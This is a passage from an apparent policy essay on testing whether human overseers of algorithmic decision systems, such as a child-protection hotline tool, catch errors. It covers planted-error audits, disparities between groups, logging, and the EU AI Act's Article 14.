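About 100 planted errors would be enough to estimate the catch rate to within roughly 10 percentage points. If one case in 50 contained a planted error and a team reviewed 500 cases a day, collecting 100 would take ten working days. Planted errors should stay rare, because overseers who expect frequent errors become more suspicious and would catch more in the test than in ordinary work.

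The deployer could use the same sample to compare the system alone with the system plus its overseers. Where mistakes are minor and reversible, it could also ignore overrides at random for a while, as the car-parts retailer did. It should not do that in child protection, where it could instead record the worker's decision and the system's recommendation separately, and later have experts judge a sample of cases without knowing which came from the worker and which from the system.

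Results should also be separated by group. Green suggests tracking overrides for racial disparities, because the average can look acceptable even when overseers correct errors more often for one group than for another. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in racial disparities after the hotline adopted the tool, whereas American judges' overrides had widened them.

The deployer should also record what independent information overseers could open and how often they opened it. The log needs to contain the inputs and the exact output shown on screen, because Allegheny County could not have established which scores were wrong without both.

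Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, so a regulator that asked for these figures today would have to rely on the requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively". The European Commission promises further guidance on the requirements for high-risk systems in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), and most of the technical standards are unfinished. The guidance or the standards could specify a test with planted errors and require a first round before deployment, as Green proposes.

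A regulator should ask for results by team and by oversight design rather than by employee. Individual catch rates would make it easy to blame whoever missed an error. If a whole team catches few planted errors, the deployer has to change the trigger, the display, the timing or the workload, or stop using the system.
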